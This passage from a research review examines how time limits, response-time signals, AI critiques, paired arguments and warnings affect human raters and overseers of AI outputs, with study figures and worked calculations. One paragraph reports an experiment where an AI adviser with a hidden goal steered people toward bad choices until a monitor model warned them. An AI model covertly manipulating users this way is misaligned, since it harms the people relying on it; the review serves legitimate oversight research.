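Written reasons may not help much either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and 91% of the time they did not report the swap. One person praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. People could not see the two answers side by side when explaining their choices, so the result doesn't show that those choices were careless. But a plausible reason is weak evidence that the rater carefully compared the answers.

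Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with the user. This requires a way to detect the unwanted feature. A program can often detect agreement or excessive length, but developers use raters largely because programs can't detect every fault, so penalties can't correct for everything that hurried raters overlook.

### Response time as a sign of preference strength

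A label records which answer someone preferred, but not how strongly. Several researchers have tried to estimate the strength of a preference from how long the person took to choose, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Most of this work uses a drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people make quick choices.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, describe the version most often used. Evidence for one option or the other builds up over time, with random fluctuations, and the person chooses when it reaches a barrier at $+a$ or $-a$. If $r$ is the difference between the options' scores, the probability of choosing the first option and the average decision time are

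$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

Apart from a scaling factor, the first equation is the Bradley–Terry model. The second equation adds information that choices lack, especially when a preference is strong. With $a = 1$, people choose the better option 98% of the time if $r$ is 2 and almost 100% of the time if $r$ is 4, so distinguishing these values from choices alone would take many labels. But the average decision takes about half as long when $r$ is 4. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found that response times help most when preferences are strong.

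The barrier $a$ represents caution. A hurried person may lower it by settling for less evidence, which makes their quick choice look like a strong preference.

| Rater and pair | Score difference $r$ | Barrier $a$ | Average time | Chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater, clear pair | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Careful rater, close pair | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Hasty rater, close pair | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 67% |

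The first and last raters take almost the same time (the units are arbitrary), one because the choice is easy and the other because they stopped early. If $Y$ is +1 when a person chooses the first option and −1 when they choose the second, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{r}{a}.$$

A developer who assumes that the barrier $a$ is always 1 will therefore overestimate the hasty rater's preference by 43%. If hurrying halves the barrier, the estimate will be twice the true preference. When all raters hurry equally, the error only multiplies every estimate by the same factor, but when only some hurry, their labels gain influence.

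Overlooking a flaw creates a worse problem than having weak evidence for the sound answer. If a rater misses the flaw in a fluent answer, all the evidence they have may favour that answer, so they choose it quickly and the model treats the mistake as a strong preference.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, under the method's assumptions, a reward model can't always adapt to a new type of rater from choices alone, but can when it also has response times. The proof uses the same barriers for every rater, so it excludes the differences in caution that hurry would produce.

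The drift-diffusion model describes only the decision, but a recorded response time also includes taking in the options. For pictures this may be brief and roughly constant, but two 140-word answers take over a minute to read at an ordinary pace, while the decision itself may take a few seconds. Small differences in reading speed could hide any difference in preference. Sawarni and colleagues got good results on pictures, but they simulated the choices and times with the same model, so the results do not show that their method works on real raters.

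*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on weaker assumptions. It compares response times only within groups of similar tasks, such as one rater's choices between texts of similar length, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster choices. This removes differences between habitually fast and slow readers, but not changes within one rater's shift. If a rater starts to rush in the last hour, the method will treat the labels from that hour as the strongest preferences. Grouping by session as well would help only if the rater hurried throughout the session.

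With simulated response times, the method matched the standard approach using 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on a real dataset in which 227 people had compared chatbot answers, but response time was not a useful sign of preference strength there. They suggest this was because the recorded times included other work, such as rating each answer's truthfulness and explaining the choice.

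A fast response is more likely to reflect an easy choice if the rater had time to read both answers, usually works at that pace, and chooses the same answer when the pair is shown again in swapped positions. The rater probably skipped the comparison if the response took less time than reading the text requires, or if they speed up on every pair as a deadline approaches, including pairs that other people find hard. Between these cases, response time alone can't distinguish an easy choice from a skipped comparison, and a rater who reads everything but misses a fault will look like one who found the choice easy.

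Agreement between raters worked better than time as a sign of preference strength on the same dataset. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement, the reward model's accuracy on a separate test rose by 3.0 percentage points. But hurried raters can agree because they all missed the same flaw, and the method will then train the reward model on a strong preference for the flawed answer.

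## How much time to allow for each judgment

Giving hurried raters more time should improve their labels, but it also yields fewer labels for the same money. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether more time to reflect helps or hurts training overall, given the smaller amount of data.

### One slow judgment or three quick ones

Suppose a company can spend nine minutes of rater time on a program. One rater who takes all nine minutes gives the right verdict 75% of the time. Three raters who take three minutes each are right 65% of the time. If the three make their mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability

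$$3(0.65)^2(0.35) + (0.65)^3 \approx 0.72,$$

so the slow rater does slightly better. But if the quick raters were right 68% of the time, their majority would be right 76% of the time and would beat the slow rater. Measuring accuracy to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 judgments with known answers, so a small pilot can't settle the choice.

Hurried raters probably don't err independently either. If all three skip the same case, such as the empty list, they will approve the same faulty program. If they are right or wrong as a group on half the programs and judge the rest independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, it is right 65% of the time, which is no better than a single rater, though the company has paid for three.

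Splitting nine minutes equally among three raters also requires each of them to read the task and the program. If reading takes two minutes, each has one minute left to look for faults, while a single rater with all nine minutes has seven.

Training a reward model, however, doesn't require the right verdict on every pair. The company could spread its three quick labels over three different pairs and let the model average out the mistakes. The information in a label that is right with probability $p$, when either answer is equally likely to be the better one, is

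$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 for a label that is always right and 0 for a coin toss. One label at 75% carries 0.19 bits, and three at 65% carry 0.20 bits between them. On these numbers quick labels are about as good for training, though the slow judgment is still better for deciding whether to run one particular program. The calculation treats mistakes as random, though, so it doesn't hold if hurried raters lean towards the same wrong answers.

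### Where extra minutes make a difference

UK AISI adds that people should ideally make both very easy and very hard choices quickly. Suppose eight more minutes would raise a rater's accuracy from 97% to 99% on an easy pair, from 60% to 80% on a moderately hard pair, and from 50% to 52% on a very hard one. The rater should spend the extra time on the moderately hard pair, where it would improve accuracy most.

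This advice about hard choices suits tasks in which a lucky guess earns as much as a considered answer. But a guess carries no information as a training label, so a rater who can't decide should be able to say so and move on. Raters also have to judge whether more time would help. A proof in an unfamiliar field may be as opaque after an hour as after a minute, but a program with six functions may make sense after ten minutes of tracing them.

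An output can seem easy to judge only because the rater has not thought of its flaw, so a rater who rushes the cases that seem easy will approve the gift-card program.

### Deadlines with an AI answer on the screen

Several experiments have tested how time limits affect people who see an AI's answer to a problem and decide whether to adopt it. Adopting a wrong answer is a false approval. The researchers did not train any models on these decisions, so the results are evidence about the accuracy of hurried judgments but not about the value of having more judgments to train on.

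*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) tested 316 people on logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a less effective one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70. Everyone worked for 20 minutes, and half saw a timer that counted down from a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Some people saw the AI's answer with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

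| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Gave the AI's answer when it was not the best, no timer | Same, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI's answer shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

At these speeds, people who saw the AI's answer first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the timer and 16 without, for nearly the same score. But the AI was usually right, so hurried people could keep their scores up by copying it. The company needs an overseer for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in those cases copying rose by 18 points with the timer.

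In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under the timer kept working fast after it disappeared. So if a company lifts the deadline for a few difficult items in the middle of a shift, reviewers may still rush them.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found a different pattern. The study gave 485 people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer, along with an optional chatbot secretly set to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. About half the participants had 30 seconds per problem, and the rest had no limit. On problems without the chatbot, accuracy was 47% with no limit and 33% with the 30-second limit. Among frequent chatbot users, the time limit reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right, and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong.

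The 30-second limit made everyone less accurate, but it did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 75% of the time without the limit and 72% of the time with it. They followed its right advice less often with the limit (67%, down from 80%), perhaps because consulting the chatbot took up some of their time and Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

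Experts may behave differently. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

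The researchers also counted how often a wrong AI estimate turned a right answer into a wrong one, where "right" meant being on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in molecular testing. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it, but the sample is too small to rule out an increase of about four percentage points. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

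There is firmer evidence that pathologists relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that more experienced staff relied on the AI less.

In another analysis of the data, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues report that pathologists followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. Time pressure weakened this tendency, even though it increased reliance on the AI overall. Perhaps ten seconds did not give them time to form an estimate of their own for the AI to confirm.

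### Rushing with time to spare

A deadline can do harm even when people have enough time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 crowdworkers whether hotel reviews of 45 to 120 words were genuine or fake. The workers answered, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half the reviews, and then gave a final answer. They earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct final answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each mistake, and in another they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

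Without a time limit, people took about 30 seconds. With a 30-second limit, they took about 20 and were slightly less accurate. The visible countdown seems to have made them answer sooner than they had to.

Among people who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, those who were hurried corrected fewer of their own mistakes and abandoned more of their own correct answers. Hurry made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith suggest that rushed people leaned on the AI, and one participant said they "just went with it" on the timed reviews. Reliance on the AI can't be the whole explanation, because people who simply followed it would have accepted more of its correct advice and so corrected more of their own mistakes.

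The threat of losing money, by contrast, made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, with almost no gain in accuracy. Unaided people spot fake reviews of this kind only 55% of the time, so the task was too hard for extra care to help much.

### AI help at the start or after a first attempt

The clearest evidence that the effect of AI help depends on how much time people have comes from a task in which they had to find the arguments themselves. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), Zhi, Kumar and Lee had 393 people play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents that varied in relevance and reliability, then wrote an essay defending their decision. Essays scored points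 for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors and repetition.

People had 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it, or none of it.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Valid arguments, 10 minutes | Valid arguments, 30 minutes |
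|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.72 | 4.56 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.26 | 4.42 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.58 | 5.25 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.03 | 5.12 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better. This reversal was statistically reliable, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not.

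The number of arguments measures the comparison set almost directly. Twenty extra minutes added more than two arguments for people who began on their own, but only about one for those who began with the chatbot. The gap was wider for arguments that did not appear in the chatbot's replies, which increased by about two for people who started alone and hardly at all for the others. This second measure exaggerates the difference, because a chatbot that lists more arguments is more likely to include one the person had already thought of. The totals don't have this problem, and they suggest that early help can narrow the comparison set even when people have plenty of time.

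With 30 minutes, getting the chatbot only at the end helped people write less one-sided essays, though they made no more arguments than people who never had it. Eight of them had written only arguments against the offer, then added about two in favour that the chatbot had also given. People who had 10 minutes and got the chatbot at the end had only about three minutes to use it, and 38% of them said they could not use it effectively.

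### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much room people had to follow more wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's participants already followed three quarters of the wrong advice they asked for, while those in the alien puzzles started at 41%. The puzzle participants also saw the AI's answer without having to ask, so copying it saved time, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chatbot, which took time.

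The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the recommendation. Cutting the time before the first answer did not consistently change how much people relied on the AI, but cutting the time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. Hurried people may stay close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. This would explain the rise in copying when the AI's answer came first and the pathologists' greater reliance on the figure on their screens. It doesn't explain the hotel review results, where hurried people more often gave up correct first answers.

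Whether following the AI is a mistake depends on how accurate it is. In Shaw and Nave's data, frequent chatbot users without a time limit would do better than people working unaided if the chatbot were right more than about 45% of the time. Under the countdown, this threshold drops to about 35% because people do so badly on their own. The comparison is rough because people chose whether to use the chatbot. In Zhi and colleagues' pilot tests, the chatbot never misstated a document, and early access to it helped people who were short of time.

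Hurried people may also be less likely to reject bad advice. In the master's thesis *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes with AI advice that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Given enough time, people tended to disagree with the less accurate AI. Time pressure reduced this tendency but did not make them rely more on the more accurate AI.

Relying on a good AI under a deadline is sensible for someone who only wants the right answer, but an overseer who does the same adds little, because the verdict then repeats the AI's answer. A company that judges its time limits by its reviewers' average accuracy would miss this problem, because the average can stay the same while reviewers catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

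### Rules for allotting time

A fixed time limit should be based on how long people take without one. In four pilots by Zhi and colleagues, people took 20 minutes on average without a limit, felt rushed when given 10 minutes, and felt unhurried when given 30. A 20-minute limit would have hurried everyone slower than average, who may include the most careful people. Hiding the countdown until the last few minutes might prevent some of the needless rushing seen in the hotel-review experiment. It won't help if the pressure comes from a daily quota, as Rosbach and colleagues say it usually does for pathologists.

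Minimum viewing times guard against verdicts on text that nobody has read. The software could disable the buttons for as long as the answers take to read at an ordinary pace. But a minimum can't make anyone use the time well, and the crowdworkers who slowed down by 40% gained almost nothing. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article on Shaw and Nave's work, recommends prompts that make people pause and verify before accepting an AI's answer. Shaw and Nave did not test such prompts, but they found that paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback together raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%. A company could give immediate feedback on items with seeded errors, where it knows the answer, though raters would then start looking for planted mistakes.

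Letting raters choose how long to take works only if they can tell when to stop, and UK AISI treats whether they can as an open question. Feeling sure is a poor guide when an AI is involved. In Shaw and Nave's experiment on feedback, people were more confident with the chatbot available than without it (82% against 78%), and about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, a 10-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct, which would turn a 60% chance into about 65%. That may justify UK AISI's suggestion to give confident labels more weight, but it doesn't justify letting confident raters skip the check.

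Giving more time to outputs that could do serious harm is easier to defend. Suppose one output in 20 is faulty, and six more minutes per output raise a rater's chance of catching a fault from 50% to 70%. Over 100 outputs, the rater would spend ten extra hours and catch one more fault. That is a good use of time if the fault would delete a customer's records, but not if it would take an hour to repair.

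Another option is to reserve long reviews for outputs on which quick raters disagree. With the accuracies used earlier, two three-minute raters disagree 46% of the time. If a nine-minute rater then decides those cases, the final verdict is right 76% of the time and takes about ten minutes on average. That is barely better than one nine-minute rater working alone, who is right 75% of the time. More seriously, the rule misses any fault that both quick raters overlook, because they agree and the program is not sent for slow review. Sending a random share of the agreed cases to slow review would at least reveal how often that happens.

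Asking raters to form their own answer before seeing the AI's is the best supported of these rules, provided they have enough time. In the timed alien puzzles, it took 14 seconds longer and reduced how often people copied poor advice from 59% to 44%, without lowering their scores. The people most inclined to copy the AI seemed to benefit most. In an exploratory analysis, their accuracy on hard timed puzzles was 55% when the AI answered first and 70% when they answered first. Among people who copied less, accuracy was about the same either way, so for them the extra step mostly added time.

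Zhi and colleagues found that without that time, people who had to work alone for most of a 10-minute task got the lowest scores of all. A company with very short tasks may do better to let raters see the AI's help at once and check its work more often afterwards.

### Ten minutes for 27 hours of work

An overseer cannot form their own answer first when the task would take them days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports fast gains in public models' abilities that matter for AI research and development, so overseers may increasingly face work on that scale. If an AI system produces work that would take a person 27 hours, a ten-minute review takes about 0.6% of that time. Spending even 5% would mean reviewing for 81 minutes.

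The overseer could still write down what a correct result must do before looking at the AI's. Like forming an answer first, this would keep the AI's result from influencing what the overseer counts as correct, though none of these experiments tested it.

Checking work can also be much faster than doing it. Testing the gift-card program with one well-chosen price list reveals the double-counting within seconds, however long the program took to write. But the overseer has to know which list to try, and can't find out by reading through 27 hours of work in ten minutes.

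## Whether critiques and opposing arguments restore missing alternatives

Another AI model could suggest which price list to try. A critique of the gift-card program might list double-counting as a possible flaw, and a single test would confirm it. But critiques also list flaws that don't exist, and reading about those leaves a rater less time for testing.

### What reading a critique costs

Suppose a program has one flaw. It comes to an unaided rater's mind 40% of the time, and a rater who thinks of it confirms it 80% of the time, so the rater catches it 32% of the time. Now add a critique that lists the flaw 65% of the time, whether or not the rater would have thought of it. The chance that the rater considers the flaw rises to

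$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.65 = 0.79.$$

If $c$ is the chance that a rater confirms the flaw after considering it, the critique helps only if $0.79c$ is more than 0.32, so $c$ must be above about 41%. For the unaided rater $c$ is 80%, so it could fall by almost half before the critique stopped helping.

A critique can lose its advantage when the rater is short of time. Suppose it leaves the rater with eight possible flaws, only one of them real, and each takes a minute to test. With eight minutes left, the rater can test them all and catches the flaw 63% of the time, about twice as often as without the critique. With four minutes left, the rater can test only half of them, $c$ falls to 40%, and the critique is very slightly worse than none, because an unaided rater has fewer ideas and can test them all. Listing the most likely flaws first would help if the model that wrote the critique can identify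 them.

The calculation also assumes that the rater keeps looking for flaws that aren't on the list. If the critique makes them stop looking, they consider the flaw only when the critique lists it, and $c$ has to stay above 49%. They also miss every flaw the critique leaves out, including the 32% they would have caught on their own.

Some critiques omit many flaws. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 240 proposed code changes that people had already reviewed. It suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the problems they had reported. If a rater working alone has a 40% chance of thinking of a flaw, a critique that lists a tenth of the flaws does harm once it lowers that chance to less than a third, even if it takes no time to read. The study used ChatGPT-4, and newer models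 probably find more. Some of ChatGPT's extra suggestions may also have addressed real problems that the reviewers had missed.

### Critiques of summaries and code

People seem to use lists of AI-written criticisms sensibly when they have time. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked raters to write as many criticisms as they could of short summaries of longer texts. Some raters also saw up to eight criticisms from an AI model, with those it rated most helpful first. Other people had written some of the summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

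The raters had no time limit, and the help hardly changed how long they took. They didn't seem to accept the model's criticisms blindly. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't. Raters gave the model's own summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 without help and 4.9 with it, so a reward model would learn different scores from each set of ratings.

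There is a hint of narrowing in these results. Raters with help submitted about 50% more criticisms in total than unaided raters, but they wrote only about half as many of their own and took the rest from the model's list. Much of this drop may be harmless, since raters didn't need to write criticisms that were already on the screen. But some may have looked less hard because they already had a list.

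*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors planted bugs in code, and the model caught many more of them than other contractors did when reviewing without it, even though these reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes per example. The reviewers wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. So an aid can widen the set of alternatives people consider even when they have plenty of time.

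Contractors who started from the model's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than the model's. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. The deletions removed some of the bugs the model had invented, but the joint reviews still contained more invented bugs than reviews people wrote alone. McAleese and colleagues also found that a longer critique is more likely to include any given real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. They don't know which balance between the two is best for raters.

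Another test used answers that one rater had called flawless. When the model found a problem in such an answer, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. A second rater without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model had found a problem. Still, the first raters had missed these problems.

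The people in both studies were not rushed. A rater with three minutes per answer doesn't have the time that contractors spent deleting invented bugs.

### Arguments for both answers

A critique gives reasons to reject an output. An alternative is to give the rater the best case for each possible answer, which is roughly a debate with a single round. (Longer debates, in which each side can reply to the other, raise further questions about load.)

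*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then questioned a chatbot that they had been told was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's initial guess was right on exactly three of the four. Half the participants also saw the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

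The arguments made people more sceptical. Those who saw them raised the odds they gave to the chatbot's guess by a factor of about three on average, compared with five for those who didn't. People who saw the arguments were also right more often on the questions the chatbot had guessed wrong.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot alone scored 75%. The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect because the chatbot was wrong on only one question in four, so a 16-point gain on those questions would raise overall accuracy by four points.

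The evidence is weaker that the arguments made people better at telling good answers from bad ones. The researchers had planned to test whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right guesses and how far they moved towards wrong ones, but found no reliable effect. The gain on wrong guesses came from an exploratory analysis. People who saw the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, with an average error score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the others confidently following a chatbot that was usually right.

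People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had guessed wrong. In 20 of these conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced together the answer from them. The method would work less well on a model that was wrong but consistent.

Both answers were on the screen from the start, so the arguments could not add a missing answer, only reasons to take the other one seriously. The experiment also doesn't show whether the arguments help people in a hurry. People took about seven minutes per question, and the researchers excluded and replaced anyone who averaged less than two. This was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it also removed the people most like a hurried rater.

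### Twenty minutes of guided research

Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and more time in their second study. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

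The list did not improve accuracy. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. People with the list moved towards GPT-4's answer less than the others did when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the list may have added cognitive load and divided people's attention between their own ideas and the model's. The list was also poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A person who followed all six suggestions on a typical list would spend most of the 20 minutes on unhelpful questions.

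In the first group of 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse. The 39 people who took part later showed no such difference. The researchers paid this second group a $15 bonus for each right answer and made it clear that people could take longer than 20 minutes. Few did, and the groups were small enough that the change could be due to chance. But it is what we would expect if the list did harm mainly by using up time and effort.

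Doing research generally made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten other people who never saw an AI answer were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that AI help makes the best researchers less accurate, but this is worth testing because an organisation would want its best people on the hardest outputs.

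### Five minutes with a long story

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging result under a real time limit. Participants had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and they could question a chatbot that had access to the story. Another group used a chatbot to answer difficult exam questions without the five-minute limit.

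| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66% | 50% |
| The model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

The chatbot raised the group's score on the stories from 50% to 86%, closing about four fifths of the gap with unhurried readers in earlier research. The comparison is rough because those readers were different people.

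The participants' notes suggest why this worked. One participant found it most reliable to ask the chatbot for a quotation that contained the answer and then look for it in the story. This pointed people to something they had missed and also made checking faster, which raised $c$ in the earlier calculation. The four possible answers were always visible, so the time limit mainly kept people from finding evidence in the story, and the chatbot supplied much of that evidence. It might help less when someone has read everything but never thinks of the empty list.

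The study was small, with five participants per task, and the researchers dropped the best one from each because that person already outperformed the model alone. The one dropped from the story task had scored 89% unaided, apparently by reading very fast. The remaining participants learned the correct answer after every question, which overseers usually can't do.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and questioned the result on the exam questions. People who answered correctly had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. So people may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer on the rest, without judging its arguments. This strategy stops working when the person has no knowledge that the model lacks. Question difficulty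 could also explain the pattern, since harder questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

This pattern did not appear for the stories, where right and wrong answers both came after about 4.5 messages. The objection therefore does not undermine the time-limited result.

### Second opinions and warnings

A second opinion takes almost no time to read, but it gives the rater no reason to change their mind. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw an answer from another person.

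In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion made people more likely to reject the AI's advice, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and decisions took longer. A second experiment with 516 people gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the opinion to a person or to another AI model.

One would expect this if people treated disagreement as a general warning. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so an adviser who disagreed with it at random would cast doubt on three right answers for every wrong one.

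People in the first experiment also worked very fast. The median participant finished in 176 seconds, although the 20 reviews came to about 5,800 words, which would take roughly 24 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Most of them can't have read the reviews properly. A second opinion could have prompted an attentive person to look at the text again, but people who skim may only count how many opinions favor each answer.

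In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion. Having this option did not slow decisions. Those who used it followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

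A model can also control when an aid appears. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions such as which candidate to hire or which files a coding agent could open. In half of the conversations, the AI model had a hidden goal of steering them towards a bad choice, and it succeeded 65% of the time. When a second, weaker model watched the conversation and sent the person private warnings, the success rate fell to 30%.

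Here the warnings supplied an alternative that people may not have considered, which was that the adviser was working against them. But when the adviser was honest, the warnings reduced the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. If a wrong choice is equally bad whether the adviser is honest or manipulative, the warnings help overall only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. That threshold would be much lower for an agent asking to open someone's private files.

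### Evidence without a verdict

People may follow an AI too closely because it gives them an answer to accept or reject. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that the AI instead provide evidence for and against whichever possibilities a person wants to examine. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this idea with 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price.

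The AI measured the weight of evidence that a feature $x$, such as a house's age, gave to a possible price $h$:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

The result is positive if the feature is more common in houses at that price than in others, and negative if less common. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence on it. A second group saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence on all three prices, without the AI's answer. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

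| | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Rejected the AI's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence on the AI's answer only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Each group took about 18 minutes to finish the experiment, so the extra evidence did not slow people down. The people who saw all of it also gave the most accurate probabilities.

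Hiding the AI's answer reduced copying from 74% to 54%. Adding the evidence on the other prices didn't reduce it further, but it helped people recognise when the AI was right. Showing the full evidence instead of the AI's answer could lead to more right choices only if the AI was wrong more than about 24% of the time. An overseer might accept fewer right choices overall to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

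Bad evidence can still mislead people who see every alternative. In a smaller follow-up experiment, one house had a high price, but the evidence pointed to a medium price. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium.

Research on raters also suggests that much of the harm comes from showing them the model's judgments. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of AI help. When the model was wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and judgments together cut their odds of giving the right label by more than half. Without the judgments, raters did only slightly worse than unaided, and the difference was not statistically significant.

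Showing people two possible answers instead of one may not be enough to restore missing alternatives. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5 points (not statistically significant), and people adopted its wrong suggestion 61% of the time. Both candidates came from the same model, so a gap in its knowledge could affect both.

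### The same facts, arranged differently

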